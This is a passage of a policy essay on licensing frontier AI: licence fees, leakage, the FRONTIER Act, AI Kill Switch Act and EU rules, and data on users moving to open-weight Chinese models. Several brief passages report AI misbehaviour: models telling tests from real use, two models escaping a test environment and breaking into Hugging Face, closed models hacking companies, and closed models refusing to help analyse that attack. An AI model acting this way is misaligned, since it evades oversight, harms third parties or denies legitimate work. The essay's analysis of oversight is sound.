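| Newcomer training a frontier model | $200 million | $1 billion | 500% | 12.5% |

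Even the percentage charge would fall harder on a company that must spend heavily before it has many customers. An exemption for small companies would help, though the newcomer in the last row might spend too much on computing to qualify.

Revenue also overstates the large company's ability to pay. Caijing reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter. One fourth of the flat fee, $250 million, would have increased that loss by 44%. A tax on profits would not add to losses, but it would raise little for now. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable.

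### The rent that paid for 3G

A 3G licence was worth billions because it kept other companies out. Bidders expected to pay for it from the rent they would earn as a result. An AI licence open to every developer that passes a safety test keeps out nobody who qualifies, so it creates no such rent. A large fee would make entering the market more expensive.

Gruber's model of the mobile market shows the difference. In the earlier example, where customers spend 100 and a network costs 2.5, five licence holders could each pay a fee of up to 1.5 while the price stayed at 1.25 a unit. A sixth company could cover its costs at a slightly lower price, but it can't get a licence.

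Now suppose that any qualified company can have a licence. Six enter, the price falls to 1.20, and each has less than 0.3 left. If the government then announces a fee of 1.5 for all entrants, the market has room for only

√(100/(2.5 + 1.5)) = 5

companies. The sixth stays out and the price goes back up to 1.25. A fee that would have cost 3G customers nothing leaves AI customers with less choice and higher prices.

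A government could create rent by limiting the number of AI licences. With only three licences, each company in the example would have 8.6 left after paying all costs except the licence, and an auction could collect most of that for the public. But the price would be 1.50, and customers would get a fifth less for their money than with six companies. The three holders would also have a strong reason to lobby against a fourth licence. If officials gave the licences away, the holders would keep the rent.

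Christoph's permits would create some rent too, because the cap makes them scarce. A rich developer might buy more permits than it needed, to keep them from its rivals. Britain dealt with a similar danger in its 3G auction by limiting each company to one licence and reserving one for a newcomer. An AI regulator could limit each developer's share of the permits and hold frequent auctions, so that nobody held them for 20 years. Allocating permits according to past use, which carbon markets call grandfathering, would instead give most of them to the biggest users, and newcomers would have to buy from their competitors.

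AI companies may earn rent even without licences, since few others can afford the chips and staff. Faivre and Cen suggest capturing this rent by taxing profits above a set level. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect much larger gains for the owners of computers and robots if AI comes to do every job better than people. Those profits may never come, but a tax on rent would take nothing until companies had earned it, whereas the 3G bidders paid in advance for profits they only hoped to make.

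### Leakage abroad

When a carbon price drives factories to countries with laxer rules, economists call it carbon leakage. Many carbon markets, including those of the EU, China, California and South Korea, give companies free allowances partly to prevent it. Bornstein and Bedi expect "AI leakage" if developers have to buy allowances, so they propose giving them out for free.

Free allowances keep a company at home only if it would lose them by leaving. Suppose that a steelworks can earn 10 at home or 4 abroad, and that the allowances it needs at home cost 8. If it has to buy them, it earns only 2 at home, so it leaves. If it gets them free and can keep them after moving, it still leaves, because it can earn 4 abroad and sell the allowances for another 8. If it gets them only for producing at home, it stays. But tying allowances to output stops Bornstein and Bedi's scheme from capping computation.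 Free allowances also raise no money for oversight. Christoph's auctions would raise money and keep a firm cap, but they would give developers more reason to train abroad.

The 47% fall in covered emissions doesn't show that the EU solved this problem, because if a steelworks moves to a country outside the scheme, its emissions disappear from the EU's figures even though it still pollutes.

Computing may be easier to move than steelmaking, since a model trained abroad can reach customers over the internet. Bornstein and Bedi warn that even an electricity tax would encourage companies to relocate. They cite a 2024 proposal to charge data centres 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nvidia's H100 chip costs about $30,000, or 68 cents an hour over a five-year life, and draws roughly a kilowatt with its cooling. The tax would therefore add about 8% to the hourly cost of the chip, and a smaller percentage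 to the total cost including buildings, staff and the electricity itself. That might influence where a company builds its next data centre, but it would rarely justify abandoning one it had already built.

Countries could reduce leakage by adopting similar charges together. Christoph suggests that they recognise one another's audits, which would save developers from repeating the same checks. Governments could also charge customers, who are less likely to move. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes a percentage tax on customers' bills for tokens, collected through cloud companies in the country where people use the model. At a rate of 10%, $100 of tokens would carry $10 of tax wherever the data centre was. Many governments already collect sales taxes on foreign digital services in this way.

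A developer could not avoid a token tax by moving its data centres. But as Faivre and Cen point out, the tax would not cover the training of new models, which Christoph's permits are meant to control. It would also encourage companies to develop their own AI, since they would not be billed for using it.

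## The case for common rules without a licence

Once tests show that a router keeps within the technical limits, its maker may sell as many as it likes, without having to persuade anyone that it is a responsible company. Some critics of AI licensing want developers to have a similar freedom, within duties that apply to all of them. Several current rules for frontier AI work roughly this way. They make developers publish safety plans and report accidents, but let the company decide whether to release a model. Unlike the Wi-Fi rules, they don't require the product to pass a test before release.

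### The critics of 2023

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling too fast for governments to keep that ability in a few hands for long without nearly worldwide cooperation. They warned that trying to do so would concentrate power and make everyone depend on the same few models, so a flaw in one could affect thousands of products at once. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued for resilience, which means strengthening the things attackers target, and supported transparency rules and incident reporting.

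Falling costs are a good argument against a licence meant to keep an AI capability scarce permanently, but a weaker one against a licence meant to delay its spread. If rivals need a year to match the best model, hospitals and banks have a year to repair their software, provided someone tells them which flaws to fix.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, responded to Anderljung and colleagues in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that its owner will do no harm with it. He argued that a regulator that insisted on a guarantee would have to keep full access to the models from the public, which would give the companies and governments that still had it great power over everyone else. He wanted governments to regulate how people use models instead. In 2024 he opposed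 SB 1047, a Californian bill on catastrophic risks that the governor later vetoed, and argued that the law should distinguish between releasing a model's weights and deploying a product built on them. Rules on deployment work when a bank or a hospital deploys the product, because a regulator can find and fine it, but a criminal who runs a downloaded model at home will ignore them.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023), Neel Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, compared licensing with disclosure, registration and auditing, and were nearly as doubtful about these alternatives as about licensing. A licensing agency would need agreed standards and expert staff, and might protect established firms. Disclosure achieves little if nobody can verify it, and auditors paid by developers have a reason to be lenient. Guha and colleagues favoured reports of harmful incidents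 and government oversight of auditors. Daniel Ho, a co-author, still argues for incident reports after release.

### Licensed auditors, unlicensed developers

A bill before Congress would put the government in charge of the auditors. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers of the largest models into three tiers and adds duties at each tier.

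| Developer | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any amount | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release, and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million and at least $1 billion | Register, publish a safety framework, and hire an auditor each year to check that the company follows it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the framework and safeguards are good enough |

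The yearly audit of large developers is a weak check because it holds each company only to a framework the company wrote itself. Router makers would face a similar check if each chose its own power limit and a laboratory confirmed only that the maker had kept to it. The licensed auditors of very large developers would have the harder job of reporting, at least every six months, on whether the company had reduced its catastrophic risks to an acceptable level, including risks from models it uses in-house.

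The bill contains no numerical limit on risk. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage. Safeguards are acceptable if they make the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model in the earlier example, with $5 billion in benefits and $10 billion in expected damage, would fail if the chance of disaster were put at 1 in 1,000. An auditor who put it at 1 in 10,000 would calculate $1 billion in expected damage and pass the model. No existing method could settle which estimate was right.

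Each auditor would propose its own tests and measures when it applied for a licence, and the Commerce Department would decide whether they were adequate. King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, considers this the bill's great virtue, because Congress would not have to write today's technical standards into law. King traces the idea to a 2023 proposal by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who wanted licensed private regulators to compete.

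King expects competition to reward good auditors, since no developer wants a slow or incompetent one. But developers would choose their own auditors, and may well want lenient ones. The main safeguard is that the department must revoke an auditor's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the auditor had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Victims could hardly ever sue an auditor, because the bill protects licensed auditors from claims over catastrophes except where wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Anthropic's idea of assigning evaluators at random would deal more directly with the risk that developers pick lenient auditors.

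Under the bill, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a statement with the department and paid a fee. The statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contacts, the fee covers only the cost of the register, and the bill gives officials no power to turn down a complete filing. This requirement resembles the ordinary telecoms licences of the 1990s, which any firm that met the published conditions could get for an administrative fee. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is small for a company that has spent at least $1 billion on AI.

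The government could still stop a model in an emergency. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, and then issue a final order for 90 days at a time. This would be the government's only legal way to restrict a frontier model on that ground. The secretary would have to give reasons to the developer and, within three days, to Congress.

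These limits are weaker for short orders. The secretary would have to publish final orders but not provisional ones, and until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. The controls on Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, an order of that length could begin and end without the public seeing it or a judge reviewing it.

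The bill has gone to two House committees. It grew out of a draft of nearly 300 pages that would have overridden many state laws on AI development, and more than 200 state legislators signed a letter opposing that part. According to King, the new version overrides only new state rules on a few matters, such as audits and incident reports. The text is less clear, because it stops states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. A court might have to decide whether an existing law counts as new.

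### Europe, California and the White House

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act (2024) has imposed duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in Europe. Developers must document the model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They must notify the European Commission when a model qualifies, but don't need its approval to release it. The Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

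California's SB 53 (2025) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model. Frontier developers have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. A violation can cost up to $1 million, but the law doesn't give the state power to approve or block a model. The FRONTIER Act borrows much of this structure and adds the auditors.

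The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, relies on promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. A company monitors what its models can do and how they behave, an internal team checks that monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of independent directors oversees all three. The accord allows that governments might eventually turn these measures into law. President Trump called it morally binding. According to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026), the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

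Under the deadlines the companies accepted in December, the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards. Stan reports that each company is also to form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January. Companies face no penalty for missing a date.

| Rules | Status | Outside check | Power to stop a model |
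|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | The Commission can evaluate models itself | Yes |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | None required | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with first deadlines on 31 December | An auditor the company chooses | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in committee | An auditor the company chooses, licensed in the top tier | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risks |

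### Why a power limit works

These rules mostly regulate how a company manages risk. The Wi-Fi rules could regulate the product because power is easy to measure and limits the interference a device can cause. If a transmitter sends out P watts equally in all directions, the signal that reaches a distance of d metres has a strength of

S = P / (4πd²)

in watts per square metre. A one-watt device produces about 8 millionths of a watt per square metre at 100 metres, and a hundredth of that at a kilometre. Walls usually weaken the signal further. Suppose that nearby receivers can tolerate a strength of up to S₀. The device can disturb them only within a circle of area

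πd² = P / (4S₀)

so halving the power halves the area. An engineer who has measured the power of one router therefore knows roughly the worst that any router of that type can do, whoever buys it. (An aerial that concentrates the signal in one direction extends its reach, so the rules limit aerials too.) The limit is less help against crowding.

Nothing similar is known for AI models. Regulators can measure training computation, but a model's computation doesn't cap the damage it can do. They can also test its behaviour, but a test covers only a sample of what people may ask. Suppose that a model refuses all of n dangerous requests. If it really fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the test leaves reasonably possible:

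p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 refusals in a row, the model might still comply 0.3% of the time, or 30,000 times in 10 million such requests. Even this figure assumes the test requests resemble the real ones. Attackers don't ask at random, and once they find a wording that works, they can repeat and share it.

Tests of ability also show only the least that a model can do, whereas a power measurement shows the most power a router can emit. Testers who get a model to break into a secure network have proved that it can, but if they fail, someone with better tools or more patience may succeed later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so they may behave better during tests than afterwards.

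Harm also depends on things outside the model. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a phishing email. The text may be identical to an honest business email, so a model can't detect the fraud from the request. Spam filters can check where the message came from and where its links lead, so they are better placed to stop it. This is a good reason to fund such defences, but it also means no laboratory could certify a model as harmless in the way it certifies a router.

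### What a kill switch can reach

A radio stops interfering when its owner switches it off. A developer can likewise shut down a model that runs only on its own servers, and a second bill would make sure that developers have that ability. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a testing environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026).

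The bill would require companies to be able to stop a model, cut off individual users or shut the whole system down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so. It could also order milder steps, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability or returning customers to an earlier version. A company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force while the request was pending. If the department didn't reply within five days, the request would fail.

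The June order against Anthropic showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model quickly. Lieu argues that it also showed why the bill is needed, because the government had to improvise with an export law that left it no option between doing nothing and forcing a shutdown with worldwide effects.

The AI Kill Switch Act applies to a company only if it offers a model through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A developer that publishes weights but runs no such service falls outside the bill. A covered developer that also publishes weights would have to be able to shut down its own servers, but copies on other people's machines would keep working. The bill might reach a cloud company that earned enough from hosting another developer's open model, but not the many small hosts or someone with a powerful computer at home. It mentions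 weights mainly as something for the department to consider when it updates the definitions.

The definition of an incident also leaves out anything that happens during structured testing, and the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test. A court might decide that the test ended when the models got out, but the bill leaves this unclear.

The emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act cover altered versions of a model and new models trained largely on its output, but they bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. They would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the weights. The EU's power to order a recall has the same practical limit. Websites would probably take down their copies if a government told them to, which would slow the spread, but nobody could delete the copies already on private computers.

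Correction after release is worth much less for an open model. Suppose that criminals use a model to do $10 million of damage a day, and that its developer notices after ten days. If the model runs on the developer's servers and the developer shuts it off a day later, the damage totals $110 million. If the weights are public and the criminals can go on for two years, it totals $7.3 billion. The second figure is probably too high, because victims would improve their defences in that time, but the difference would clearly still be large.

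Hosted models are causing incidents too. In August Lieu justified the bill by pointing out that advanced closed models were already hacking other companies without permission. A kill switch is a sensible response if the company notices in time and the model hasn't copied itself elsewhere.

### Duties before release

Supporters of common rules can reply that a law doesn't have to reach every copy of a model if it reaches the company that made it. Radio regulators found it easier to supervise manufacturers than millions of listeners and drivers. The few companies that can train frontier models have offices, bank accounts and executives whom a court can summon. The threat of a fine or lawsuit can make them more careful before they publish weights.

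The size of the threat matters. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in about $186 million a day. The ordinary penalty in the FRONTIER Act, up to $1 million a day, is about 0.5% of that. The penalties for defying an order would be hard to ignore. Under the FRONTIER Act, defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, or 5% of daily revenue, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, defying an order could cost $20 million a day, or 11%. Liability for the harm itself could be larger still, up to everything the company owns.

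Timing is a bigger problem. The FRONTIER Act lists the release of weights as a change that can require a new report on the model's risks, but the developer may publish that report on the day of the release. The licensed auditor's next assessment could come up to six months later. After a bad assessment, a company could still withdraw a hosted model, but not weights it had already published. Congress could close this gap by requiring the auditor's approval before a very large developer publishes weights, though that approval would be a licence, issued by a private company, for that one step.

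Better tests would make such an approval less dependent on the auditor's opinion. For the parallel with Wi-Fi to hold, a test would have to establish an upper limit on the harm a model could do, even after users had removed its safeguards and trained it further. A second laboratory would have to get the same result, and the model would have to behave the same way whether or not it detected that it was being tested.

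No test can show that an open-weight model would resist harmful retraining by every attacker, but one could measure how much effort an attack takes. Safes already have such ratings, and one common American rating means that a safe's door withstood experts with ordinary tools for 30 minutes. An AI laboratory could give skilled testers $1 million to retrain an open-weight model for a particular purpose, such as designing a pathogen, and record whether they succeeded. A regulator could then set the same pass mark for every developer without judging anyone's safety plan. The result would go out of date as retraining became cheaper, and a developer could not take back weights it had already published.

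## Whether licensing would move users and developers to open-weight and foreign models

A licence can make the best closed models more expensive, delay their release or make them less useful. Some users would then choose models that need no licence, and some developers might publish their weights or move abroad. As with Wi-Fi and the 3G fees, only moves that licensing causes count as displacement. This matters because cheap Chinese models were already gaining users before the US government restricted any American one.

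### A test for displacement

Let A be how much more a licensed model is worth to a user than the best unlicensed one, after subtracting what it already costs extra. Suppose that a licence raises the price by c, and that waiting for approval costs the user d. The user leaves if

c + d > A

Suppose c is $1,000 a month and d is $4,000 for each of three companies. The first sorts customers' emails, which an open-weight model does equally well for $3,000 less. Its A is −$3,000, so it switched before there was a licence. The second, a software company, has an A of $2,000 and leaves when the licence is introduced. The third is a bank that uses the best model to find flaws in its own systems. Its A is $40,000, so it stays. Only the software company left because of the licence, but a count of everyone using open-weight models would also include the email sorter.

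Licensing would probably raise prices only slightly. In July 2026, a million tokens of output cost $50 on Anthropic's Fable 5 and $15 on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, according to Fortune (2026). If a licence added 5% to Fable's price, the gap would grow from $35 to $37.50. Few customers willing to pay $35 more for Fable would refuse to pay $37.50 more.

Delay could matter more. If open-weight models trail closed ones by L months, and licensing holds back each closed model by D months, the lead that customers of closed models enjoy is

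lead = L − D

If open-weight models trailed closed models by six months, a three-month licensing delay would halve the closed models' lead, because customers would be using closed models finished three months earlier. A six-month delay would remove the lead. This calculation assumes that open-weight models need no licence and that their developers progress at the same speed whatever happens to closed models.

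A licence could also make a model less useful by requiring stricter safeguards, and legitimate users might then switch to open-weight models. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack, so it used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. No licence had required the closed models to refuse.

### How far open-weight models trail

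*Open-weight models*, a series of measurements by the research group Epoch AI, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of about three months in October 2025 and four months in early 2026. The four-month lag equaled 8 points on an index of general capability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to Epoch AI. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index, on which the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 as of 17 June, a level that a closed model had first reached 3.4 months earlier. Fable, which was offline at the time, scored 60.

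Open models' lag behind the frontier depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private tests may be the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. In hacking, Epoch AI measured a lag of 6 to 7 months in October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute had estimated it at 4 to 7 months, as reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

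On these figures, a four-month licensing delay would erase the closed models' general lead but leave them two or three months ahead in hacking. The government took 13 days to clear GPT-5.6 for full release, about a tenth of a four-month lead. If a regulator always worked that fast, customers would have little reason to leave.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, five weeks after Anthropic released Fable. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 tests for which Moonshot published results. K3 beat Fable on 12 of them and the top version of GPT-5.6 on 19. Moonshot chose the tests, so the comparison probably favours K3, but K3 was evidently not far behind.

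### Chinese developers and the cost of running their models

Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a deliberate strategy in which Chinese developers publish their weights and charge little, and wide use then helps them improve the models. Users have made more than 100,000 altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, the largest such family on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads by August 2025 and were more than 400 million ahead by March 2026.

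American companies publish weights too. The start-up Thinking Machines released its first open-weight model in July 2026, and Nvidia is expanding its Nemotron family, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenAI and Google offer open-weight models but keep their most capable systems closed, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

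The price gap is large even after accounting for how many tokens each model needs to finish a task. According to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*, the research firm Artificial Analysis measured average costs per task of $2.75 for Fable, $0.95 for K3 and $0.04 for DeepSeek's most capable model. Prices also change quickly. In June, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) gave the price of DeepSeek's V4 Pro as $3.48 per million output tokens. Six weeks later, Fortune gave it as $0.87, a quarter as much.

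A model with published weights is free to copy, but running a large one is expensive. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which fill 1,400 gigabytes if each takes up half a byte. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes 18 chips, which cost about $540,000 at $30,000 each. Most users therefore rent access from a company that hosts the model. Several companies can host the same model, and competition between them lowers the price. DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model in July, while the cheapest outside host charged $0.18.

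How much people use these models depends on who is counted. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, American companies sent more than 30% of their tokens to Chinese models every week from 8 February 2026, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025 (Quartz, 2026). But *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (Ramp, 2026), which draws on the spending records of Ramp's payment customers, found that only 5.8% of American businesses that pay for AI used marketplaces and hosts of this kind in June. Of these businesses, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. They spent a median of $248 per employee on AI that month, about 23 times as much as the typical business that pays for AI. These heavy users seem to be adding cheap models for routine work rather than giving up closed ones.

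### Usage while Fable and GPT-5.6 were restricted

The closest thing to a natural experiment came in the summer of 2026. Fable and Mythos were unavailable for 18 days in June, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved partners from 26 June to 9 July. If restrictions send users to open-weight models, use of those models should have jumped in those weeks and then grown more slowly or fallen.

The most detailed figures come from Vercel, a company whose gateway passes requests from applications to AI models. The table combines three of its monthly reports from 2026: *DeepSeek enters the fight for token volume, Anthropic continues to dominate spend*; *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens*; and *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%*.

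| Month in 2026 | Restrictions | DeepSeek's share of tokens | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | None | Under 1% | 11% | Under 4% |
| May | None | 17% | At least 17% | Under 4% |
| June | Fable offline from the 12th, GPT-5.6 limited from the 26th | 22.6% | 29% | Just under 4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 limited until the 9th | About 25% | 36% | 8.6% |

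DeepSeek made its biggest gain in May, after it introduced its V4 models and before the government restricted anything. It gained about 6 points in June and 2 in July. The open-weight share of spending didn't jump until July, when Fable was back on sale. Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for more than 90% of that growth.

Vercel's figures also allow a rough upper limit on how much of Fable's own work could have moved. In July, Anthropic took 65.1% of spending on 29.8% of tokens, so its average token cost about 2.2 times the gateway's average. Fable was dearer than Anthropic's other main models and took 13.2% of spending, so its share of tokens was at most

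13.2% / 2.2 = 6%

If customers would have used Fable as much in June as they did in July, and all of that work went to open-weight models for the 18 days Fable was offline, its absence would have added 18/30 × 6 = 3.6 points to the open-weight share for June. That share rose by 18 points between April and June, so the direct loss of Fable explains at most a fifth of the rise.

Some of the work went to closed models instead. Anthropic's share of spending fell from 65% in May to 61% in June, while OpenAI's rose from 13.3% to 16.1%. Spending understates moves to cheap models, because work that cost $50 on Fable would cost $4.40 on GLM-5.2. But Fable's customers had good closed alternatives throughout, including Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, and they had not come to depend on Fable, since it had been on sale for only a few days.

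Vercel reports that nine in ten of the teams using Fable in July had never used it before, although its daily volume returned almost exactly to its level before the ban. The early customers may have gone elsewhere, or few teams may have had time to try Fable in June. If 100 teams tried it in the first four days and all of them came back in July, along with 900 new teams, nine in ten would still be new. The share of June's teams that returned would show which explanation is right, but Vercel doesn't give it.

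The ban's effect is also hard to separate from the effect of a new model. Z.ai made GLM-5.2 available through Vercel on 16 June, four days after Fable went offline, and its daily volume there grew about fifty-fold by the end of the month. Gordon reports that Z.ai's shares rose by over 30% in one day, which might reflect the ban, the new model or both. Moonshot launched K3 after both restrictions had ended, yet its daily volume on Vercel tripled between its launch week and the last week of July, so a strong, cheap open-weight model can evidently spread fast without a ban.

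The pattern on OpenRouter is similar. Customers there used the top American and Chinese developers' models about equally in May, according to The Economist. In June they used American models two-thirds more and Chinese models three times as much, so the Chinese share of the two rose from half to

3 / (3 + 1.67) ≈ 64%

Chinese models' share jumped in the month of the ban, but use of American models grew too. The trend also began before the ban. eNCA's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. The four most-used models there were already Chinese by the week the ban began. Chinese models' share of use by American companies reached 57% in one week of July, after Fable's return.

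Among American businesses as a whole, hardly anything changed. The share paying Anthropic rose 1.4 points to 42.4% in June, the month it withdrew its best models. The share using model marketplaces and hosts rose from 5.8% in June to 6.1% in July (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis*) and 6.4% in August (Ramp, *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, 2026). It had been growing at about the same pace since January. Ramp counts companies that pay anything at all, so a company that moved half its work away from Anthropic would still count as a customer.

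### What customers said

Customers' statements suggest a larger effect than the usage data do. Barndoor AI's head, Oren Michels, told AFP, in the report carried by eNCA, that a product that depends on one frontier model becomes much less reliable if that model can suddenly disappear. Haitham Mengad, a co-founder of the music company Stems Labs, compared losing Fable to losing a drug and said the episode had shown the value of open models. Palazzolo reports in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* that developers and executives felt burned by building on closed models, but adds that rising costs were also pushing them toward open ones. Raffi Krikorian, chief technology officer of the browser maker Mozilla, called the ban a "shot across the bow".

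These people were mostly describing open-weight models as backups. A company may send a backup little work until its main model fails, so the change might not show up in token counts for months. Some of the growth in open-weight models' share on Vercel in July could therefore be a delayed response to June. But K3 also came out that month, and the prices alone gave companies reason to switch. Vercel is only one gateway, and Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* warns against treating its figures as shares of the whole market.

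Customers outside the United States had more to fear, because the order singled them out. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told Gordon that companies and governments would explore models from elsewhere until Washington made its criteria clear. He named Mistral, Cohere and capable Chinese open-source models as options. Japan, however, suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another American company. None of the usage figures counts these foreign customers separately, so it is unknown how many of them moved, although they were the group most likely to.

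Triolo's comment also points to a difference between the June order and a licensing law. The order cut off a model people were already using, without notice or published reasons. A law with known criteria and deadlines would delay new models, but companies would have less reason to fear losing the ones they already used. The events of summer 2026 are therefore better evidence about sudden withdrawals than about the steady delay in the formula.

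### Models that reached Europe late

Europe has had longer delays, though none was due to a frontier AI licence. Google opened its Bard chatbot to about 180 countries in May 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, while the Irish data protection regulator sought more information. OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024 and opened it in the EU at the end of February 2025. Each delay lasted two to three months, which is at least half of a four-month lead.

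Meta went further and withheld open-weight Llama models from Europeans. In July 2024 it said it would withhold models that could process images, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. When it released two such models that September, as part of Llama 3.2, its terms gave no rights to people and companies based in the EU, although Europeans could still use products that others had built on them. Europeans who wanted to build on open weights could turn to Alibaba's Qwen or to Mistral. European rules may therefore have moved some developers to Chinese models, but no one seems to have measured how many. In this case, regulation also deprived Europeans of American open-weight models, the opposite of what the displacement argument predicts.

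The best measurement of how users respond to losing access to a model comes from Italy, whose data protection authority caused OpenAI to block ChatGPT there for most of April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for bypassing internet blocks. Some users evidently kept using ChatGPT this way instead of looking for another product. Hardly any open-weight models of comparable quality existed then, so users today would have more choice.

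### Why developers might publish weights or move

Publishing weights lets a developer avoid a licensing rule only if the rule is limited to hosted services. ControlAI's training licence would apply before there were any weights to publish, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill explicitly covers open-source releases. But a developer could avoid the AI Kill Switch Act by publishing weights and leaving others to run the model. The developer would lose most of its hosting revenue, so a company like Anthropic is unlikely to do this, but a newcomer with little revenue would lose less.

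A developer can avoid a licensing rule by moving its training abroad only if the rule depends on where models are trained. Suppose that a developer earns $20 billion a year in a country where a licence would cost it $1 billion a year in expenses and lost sales. If the country licenses only training on its own soil, the developer can train elsewhere and keep selling there. If the country licenses every model sold there, the developer can avoid the $1 billion cost only by giving up $20 billion in sales. If it earned only $500 million there and the licence still cost $1 billion, it would leave. The EU can therefore get foreign developers to comply more easily than a small country can, because they would lose more sales by leaving.

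Threatening to deny market access puts less pressure on a developer that gives its model away. But most people who use a model as large as K3 need someone else to host it, and a government can regulate hosts and cloud companies on its own territory. Regulating them would keep the model from most ordinary customers, but not from people who rent chips abroad or own enough chips to run it.

The need for chips and money also ties developers to a few countries. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. In November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reported that a new Commerce Department rule and countermeasures by American developers were threatening methods that Chinese companies had long relied on. An American developer that moved to China would also be short of chips. The Gulf states are a more realistic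 destination, because they have money and want AI of their own, but they too buy American chips. Washington could make those exports conditional on safety rules. A strict British training licence would be easier to escape than an American one, because Britain does not control those exports.

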